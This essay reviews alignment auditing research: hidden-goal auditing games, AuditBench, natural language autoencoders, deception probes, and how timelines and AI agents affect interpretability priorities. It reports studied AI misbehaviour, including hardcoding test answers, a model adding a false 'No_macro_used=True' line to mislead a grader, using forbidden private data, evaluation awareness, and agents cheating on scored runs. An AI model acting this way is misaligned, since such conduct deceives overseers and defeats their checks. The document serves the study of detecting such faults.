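The winning teams relied on the training data, where finding the invented study more or less revealed the answer. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but failed with one that wasn't trained on them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, suspect that the SAE worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Such a search wouldn't help with a real fault whose source is rare in the data, or that has no single source.

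Simple questioning didn't reliably reveal the hidden goal either. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of the model from Llama 3.3 70B. When given a text about an assistant with strange habits that broke off just before naming the cause, the original model had revealed its goal in 11.4% of its continuations, but the copy almost never did. An SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature that became active wherever the copy showed one of its quirks. But in the unmodified Llama this feature mostly responded to scientific and technical text, and nobody ran a game to test whether an auditor would have understood it.

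### AuditBench

A single planted goal is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger one, with 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some secretly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team implanted each behaviour both with example conversations and, separately, with documents describing it, and then used two methods to train each version not to confess.

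The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Giving the model unformatted text to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
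| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Tools that use activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. When models had the stronger training, auditors with these tools did between three and four percentage points worse than auditors who could only chat.

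An extra tool can hurt because it distracts the auditor, or because the auditor can't turn its output into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but auditors kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. This was probably partly due to the limits of Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, and a more capable one might get more out of the same features. The SAE did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, but prefilling with a helper model raised it to 15.

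It's hard to know which way these results would shift for real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model, which may make planted faults easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely. A commenter on Nanda's reply to Amodei raised the opposite concern, that behavioural methods such as trick questions may work in the laboratory but fail on a commercial model, because companies put far more work into making it seem friendly than researchers put into a test model. In that case, the model's internals might be more reliable evidence than its answers.

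In a separate auditing game in 2025, black-box access wasn't enough for auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. So behavioural tools don't always work best, although they did on average in AuditBench.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went back to the original game with a tool that needs no list of features. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One describes an activation vector $h$ in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the words alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$, and researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

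$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Guessing the average activation $\bar h$ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The team's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This time the researchers trained both the autoencoder and an SAE on generic text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the autoencoder found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time without access to any training data. Auditors without the autoencoder found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that labelled the habit as a known bias of reward models.

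This answers much of the objection to the 2025 game, since these auditors had no incriminating documents to find. But the result depended on which layer the researchers chose. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual quirks but never the reason for them. The researchers had also extended the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after deciding that the old one gave too little. When auditors could search just the first stage of the training data, they found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder was nearly a distraction.

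### Explanations that may be invented

The autoencoder is trained for accurate reconstruction rather than truth, and its descriptions contain many false statements. One wrongly stated that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, but claims about a detail only 24%. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

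The same critique tests what can be inferred from the reconstruction score. Before the main training, Anthropic teaches the autoencoder to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model reading a text might be thinking. The critics changed those guesses in experiments on an open model with 7 billion parameters. When they ended every guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the main training soon removed the demand. When they had Claude make false guesses, 99.3% of the finished autoencoder's claims were implausible, but it still scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one.

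One explanation is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each guess about the last word reached 0.67. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a description is true. The critics used a small model and a fifth as much data as Anthropic's comparable run, and their normal autoencoder's descriptions were far less plausible than those from the one for Opus 4.6. But their scores were higher than the 0.61 they quote for Opus, which supports their point about the score.

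Editing a description and watching what the model does is a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and converted the difference between the original and edited versions into a steering vector. Steering the model with this vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random one, so the descriptions captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

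Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model knows it is being tested. They are convenient when someone already has a hypothesis, but the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move their oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. An unprompted description is better evidence because the model writing it has no question to guess from. Even so, that model may be inferring what a model would probably think about such a text and reporting it as what this one did think.

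### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known audit of a real model's internals. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. These features were active when the model processed emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

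Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test in which the model had to train a content filter and could improve its results by using private user data marked "Do Not Use". The model normally left the data out. When researchers suppressed its "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model used the data and wrote that it was explicitly violating the policy.

Google DeepMind's team later questioned whether the steering had revealed this behaviour or caused it, but Anthropic had already looked for evidence that didn't involve steering. Its researchers collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model to 100 prompts that offered a chance to misbehave, then checked whether how strongly the features activated without steering predicted which answers were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only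 weakly. So recognising tests probably did restrain the model, but it explained only a small part of why some answers were misaligned and others weren't.

Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that similar steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but barely changed how often it misbehaved. This is some evidence against the idea that such vectors make any model misbehave. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 had not trained on prompts resembling the tests, so Hua guesses that it relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. Another possibility, raised by a commenter, is that steering can stop a model from talking about tests while it continues to take them into account.

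The audit didn't uncover a hidden goal. Anthropic writes that the result can be explained without strategic deception, because noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles. Fortune (2025) quotes Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, as saying it couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

### Probes for deception

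A developer would also like to be alerted whenever a deployed model lies. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring but actually work. However, training a probe to detect deception requires examples of lies, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believed it was false.

The audit of Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to label an answer as deceptive. Testers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception at the token where Opus gave its answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method showed that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mostly on that result. A probe would learn something different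 depending on whether its training set labelled this answer as a lie.

Researchers can get clear labels by setting up the deception themselves. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes could detect when "sleeper agents", models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour, were misbehaving. The researchers know when such a model is misbehaving because they planted the trigger. They can also tell a model to lie, but then it is following instructions, and the probe may learn to detect role-play instead of deception.

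The steering tool in AuditBench suggests that this is a practical problem. Sheshadri and colleagues made its vector from pairs of honest and dishonest answers. When they steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and auditors wasted time on false leads. The vector must have represented something besides truthfulness, and a probe trained on the same pairs might have the same flaw. Researchers could test a deception probe on a model that believes something false. A good probe should not react when the model states that belief, but should react when the same model says something it doesn't believe.

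### Internals in 2026 audits

Anthropic used autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, though the model never wrote this. The false line was already suspicious, so the descriptions mainly added evidence about the motive.

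The clearest benefit was in diagnosing a less sinister fault, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. This accounts for nearly every step from the tool's output to the cause of the fault, and anyone with access to the training data can check the conclusion without trusting the descriptions.

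The researchers also looked for test awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't mention. They found signs of it in 16% of tests for destructive behaviour while coding and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Recognising a famous benchmark is less worrying than recognising a test designed to catch bad behaviour. In most cases, the signs became rarer when the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens indicated awareness, and their method missed awareness that the model had stated openly in the blackmail test.

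Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internals appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The model mentions tests more often than earlier models did, but this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

These findings have affected how Anthropic interprets its tests and where it looks for faults, but there is less evidence that they determine whether a model is released. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the increase to 8%. Even when steered, the model behaved at least about as well as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, so withholding it would have left customers with models that behaved no better. The audit was a stronger argument for realistic tests than for withholding the model, and Anthropic used it that way.

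Evidence from a model's internals might matter more if it exposed a dangerous goal, but people would still have to believe it. One commenter on Nanda's post doubts that non-behavioural methods could convince others that a model is deceptive. In the Mythos case, the false line would probably persuade more outsiders than the description of the model's internals.

### Finding a fault and clearing a model

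Auditors who find a hidden goal can test it in other ways, as Anthropic did with the language switching. If they find none, they have to ask whether they missed something. Nanda asks whether people would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts they cover. Nanda added that unwanted behaviour could be hidden inside the explanation itself, in the exact strengths of the features or in features whose labels don't quite match their meaning.

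A rough calculation shows how little a clean audit proves with current tools. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a hidden goal, $d$ the chance that an audit finds it, and $f$ the chance that an audit wrongly accuses a clean model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and $f$ is 1%, both invented figures, and $d$ is 15%, the top of the range for auditors who had the autoencoder but no training data. An accusation would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 63%, enough to justify a serious investigation, while a clean result would lower it only to 8.7%. The audit would have to catch 99% of hidden goals for a clean result to lower the probability to about 0.1%.

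Repeating the audit helps less if the misses share a cause. If misses were independent, 20 clean audits would reduce the chance to about 0.5%, but an autoencoder trained on the wrong layer could miss the goal all 20 times. This supports Nanda's case for combining methods that fail in different ways.

With 2027 less than a month away, these results are well short of what Anthropic hoped for. Even after its pre-release audits, Anthropic didn't expect misalignment as severe as in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. The target is too vague to measure the shortfall exactly, because Amodei's essay doesn't define "reliably" or "most". Many problems are easier to find than a goal a model has learned to hide.

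### What would settle it

A convincing test would have to include models with no hidden behaviour. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the auditor always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors would report a problem in a model that has none. Developers need to know that false-positive rate before they can act on an auditor's report.

The test should also use faults that nobody planted. Developers keep old versions of their models and know about problems that were discovered only after release. They could give those versions, without the training data, to teams of auditors who have never heard of the problems. Half the teams would get access to activations, and all of them would get the same time and computing power. Claude Mythos 5 would be a good case because it behaved recklessly in the cybersecurity tests.

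If the teams with activations found most of these faults and rarely flagged a sound model, Anthropic would have met a reasonable version of its target, and developers could start to give weight to a clean audit. If they found only a few that the other teams missed, the tools would still be worth using alongside other methods, as Nanda recommends. If they found none, researchers working on auditing would do better to focus on realistic tests and on methods such as the prompts that did best in AuditBench.

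## How timelines and automated research change which problems come first

A method that reliably finds hidden goals helps only if it is ready before developers build a model dangerous enough to need it. Nobody knows how much time that leaves. Researchers who agree about what today's tools can do may still choose different problems because they disagree about how much time they have or how much of the work AI will do.

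### How soon the work should pay off

DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two reasons, one of which is that AGI might arrive in two to five years. The team isn't sure it will, but it gives extra weight to work that would be useful by then because it considers short timelines the most important ones to prepare for.

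The other reason would apply even if AGI were 20 years away. The team believes that long-term progress usually breaks into shorter steps, and that researchers who can check each step get further for the same effort. Someone confident that AGI is decades away can therefore reject the urgency and still accept the case for proxy tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think. Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything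 down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Two of the field's best-known teams have moved away from full reverse engineering in about two years. This is good evidence that short-term work is useful now, but weaker evidence about what the whole field should do, because both teams work for companies that release frontier models, and those companies face the immediate problems first.

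### Will today's methods outlast today's models?

Research that produces useful results soon is usually about current models, but AGI may have a different design. This is why Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, prefers knowledge that applies beyond today's models.

The most discussed design change is a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. A vector can hold much more information than a token, so DeepMind's team thinks that developers will probably switch to such models eventually, and that monitoring written reasoning will then stop working. One commenter on Gao's essay imagines a worse case, in which a model encrypts its thoughts and passes every test until it is too late.

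A switch to reasoning in vectors instead of text would hurt some pragmatic methods far more than others. Nobody could read the reasoning or edit a sentence of it. Developers could still use probes on activations, but would have to retrain them. Tools that translate activations into text would become much more valuable if people could trust them. Reading the reasoning is one of the simple baselines that interpretability tools now struggle to beat, and the possibility of losing it is a reason to keep developing some of these tools even though they don't yet outperform it. Lindsey makes a similar argument about the decline in monitorability that has already begun.

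Deep understanding can go out of date too. Induction heads are attention heads, so a model without attention would have to copy earlier text in some other way. Findings about superposition should last longer, since any network that represents more features than it has dimensions must use it. How long a finding lasts probably depends more on how closely it is tied to one architecture than on how complete it is.

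Researchers could test this by applying the methods they developed on one generation of models to a model with a new design and counting how many still work after retraining. The result would be most informative for a design that developers adopt, but nobody knows yet which kind of vector reasoning that will be.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a researcher has to choose between a monitoring project and an attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks. All the numbers in this example are invented. The value of a project is

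$$V = p \times r \times t$$

where $p$ is its chance of success, $r$ is the share of the total risk it removes if it succeeds, and $t$ is the chance that it is ready in time.

The monitoring project has a 60% chance of success, would remove 2% of the risk if it works, and is certain to be ready in time, so its value is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. Full reverse engineering has a 5% chance of success but would remove 40% of the risk, which gives 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Because it needs ten years, that figure must be multiplied by the chance that ten years remain. The two projects have equal value when that chance is 60%.

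If the risk of running out of time is the same every year, a 60% chance of having ten years implies a risk of about 5% a year. At 10% a year, that chance falls to about 35%, and reverse engineering is worth only 0.007.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Changed assumption | Chance of having ten years at which the projects are equal |
|---|---|
| Monitoring has a 30% chance of success | 30% |
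| There is a 50% chance that a new design makes the monitor useless | 30% |
| Monitoring removes 3% of the risk | 90% |
| Reverse engineering has a 10% chance of success | 30% |
| Reverse engineering has a 3% chance of success | 100% |
| Reverse engineering removes 20% of the risk | None (monitoring is always better) |

If reverse engineering took five years, the break-even point would still be 60%, but it would now refer to the chance that at least five years remain. At a risk of 10% a year, that chance is about 59%, so the projects would be almost equal.

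The 5% chance of fully understanding a frontier model is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 3% chance from a 10% chance, yet the break-even point is 100% at the first and 30% at the second. Two people with the same timeline can therefore disagree about which project to join. The calculation is more useful for finding out which number they disagree about than for deciding what to do.

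It also assumes that each project either fully succeeds or produces nothing of value, and it ignores how one project could help the other. If early tools from the reverse-engineering project raised the monitoring project's chance of success from 60% to 70%, the value of reverse engineering would rise by 0.002 and the break-even point would fall to 50%.

The calculation also leaves out how many people already work in each area. Suppose 50 people work on monitoring and 20 on reverse engineering, and that one more person adds the area's value divided by the number already there. A newcomer would add 0.00024 by working on monitoring, or 0.001 times the chance that ten years remain by working on reverse engineering. The break-even chance would fall to 24%.

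Real staffing figures are too rough for this kind of calculation. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on that approach, but doesn't explain how it got that number. Its sample of names includes Lee Sharkey, who works on decomposing weights, and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the category is loose. In 2025 Wiblin said interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, also without giving a method. Together these figures suggest that pragmatic work was a minority of the field in 2025, but they don't show how many of the other researchers were trying to understand whole networks. Both figures also predate Lindsey's announcement. If more people have followed the two company teams since then, a newcomer has a better reason to choose ambitious work than the 2025 figures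 imply.

### What AI agents can already do

The ten years in the example assume people work at their present speed, but AI agents already do some of the research. In July 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won the hidden-goal auditing game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

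In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component did in six circuits that people had already analysed. The agent proposed hypotheses, wrote new test sentences and ran experiments, using its tools about 14 times per component. Its explanations seemed competitive with the published ones.

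But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, did about as well. Claude had also memorised the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, including the positions of individual attention heads. Both systems did much worse when the researchers scrambled the experimental results heavily, so memory can't fully explain their performance. The published answers weren't fully reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but across 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

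Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a check that doesn't need a human answer to compare against. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The human experts' groupings of heads did best on this test, followed by the agents' groupings on average, then random ones.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on 20 searches. In each search, the agent had to find the best SAE feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text, among about 131,000 features of Gemma 2 9B. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 out of about 133, while features chosen by human experts scored 85.6. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that distinguish a concept from similar ones (92.9 against 98.9), but much worse at finding features that steer the model (31.5 against 57.8).

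The agents' experiments were often better than their conclusions. Claude Opus 5 rejected a supposed cat feature after finding that it responded even more strongly to "Copycat killer". But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote sensible test sentences and then picked a feature that responded more to the English sentence. Scores rose with the models' general ability, so newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes. However, the benchmark specifies which concept to look for, so it doesn't test whether an agent can choose a question worth asking.

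Open-ended research seems harder for agents. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* describes an August 2026 study, co-written by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, in which agents gave up promising ideas too early and ignored outside feedback. The study assessed only two papers written by agents.

### Longer tasks and less time

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. For comparison, Gao's team needed about a day to analyse each of its simplest circuits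 by hand.

The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than such benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

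METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This matters for interpretability because the field has few good tests.

AI is also shortening the time left. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that another METR investigation found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*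 (2026).

If AI doubles the speed of all research, the reverse-engineering project takes five years instead of ten, but dangerous models also arrive in half the time, so the project is no more likely to finish first. Automation helps long projects catch up only if it speeds up interpretability more than AI development, and at present the opposite seems more likely. AI agents do best when a computer can check their answers, and capabilities research has many more automatic tests than interpretability does.

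### Leave the work to AI, or learn to check it?

One inference is that people should leave laborious work to later models. Agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, and a researcher who spends a year labelling them by hand may be doing what agents will soon do in a week. Both camps can use this argument. One of Gao's commenters counts on AI labour to make ambitious research possible in time. A pragmatic researcher could reply that people should work on urgent problems now and start on whole networks once agents are good enough.

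The other inference is that people should spend time now on metrics and on learning to judge the agents' work. The best evidence comes from outside interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

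*Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (Diario TI, 2026) points out that the comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods over many rounds and the people couldn't. It also reports that reviewers flagged 39 of 1,601 runs as cheating. In some of these, agents repeated a method to exploit lucky variation in the scores. The reviewers could recognise this because they knew what a genuine improvement would look like.

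Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measure them. They warn that an automated researcher's errors may go unnoticed on tasks people can't judge well, and most interpretability research is still hard to judge. The study also makes it harder to argue for fixing faults by working with a model's internals. If agents can easily find better training data, training on that data becomes a stronger baseline for every fault that someone can measure. Interpretability would then be most useful for faults without a benchmark, such as hidden goals, where its results are also hardest to check.

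In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, the Oxford researcher Barez proposes a research agenda that keeps people involved. Its eight research questions cover the steps from an expert's question about a model to a permanent correction. For example, a doctor asks why a medical model flagged possible iron deficiency. An agent tests hypotheses about the model's internals and explains that the model relied on what is common in the patient's age group. The doctor replies that this patient is an exception. The agent then finds the components responsible, compares ways of editing them, makes the change and checks for side effects.

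Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, rather than by whether experts find them convincing. Researchers could measure this by planting errors and counting how many the experts find. But the method relies on the doctor knowing something about the patient that the model got wrong, and nobody has such independent knowledge of a model's hidden goals. The edits are also permanent, so a doctor's mistake would affect later patients. The proposal is still a research plan rather than a working system.

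The case for building metrics first seems stronger, because people can't safely hand over work to agents unless they can tell whether it was done well. But it is hard to choose tests of the right strictness. Agents can't improve a score that is zero for every method, as on Gao's hardest tests, and they would probably learn to exploit a test as weak as the one Drori's misleading circuits passed. The swap test and Karvonen and colleagues' predictions about edited prompts are more promising, because a computer can score both without being given the correct explanation.

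People may also need to do some of the laborious work themselves, because someone who has never traced a circuit may not recognise when one has been traced badly. How much they can safely postpone depends on how quickly agents improve at interpretability compared with AI development. Researchers could extend METR's approach to measure this, using interpretability problems with checkable answers and recording how long skilled people take to solve each one.
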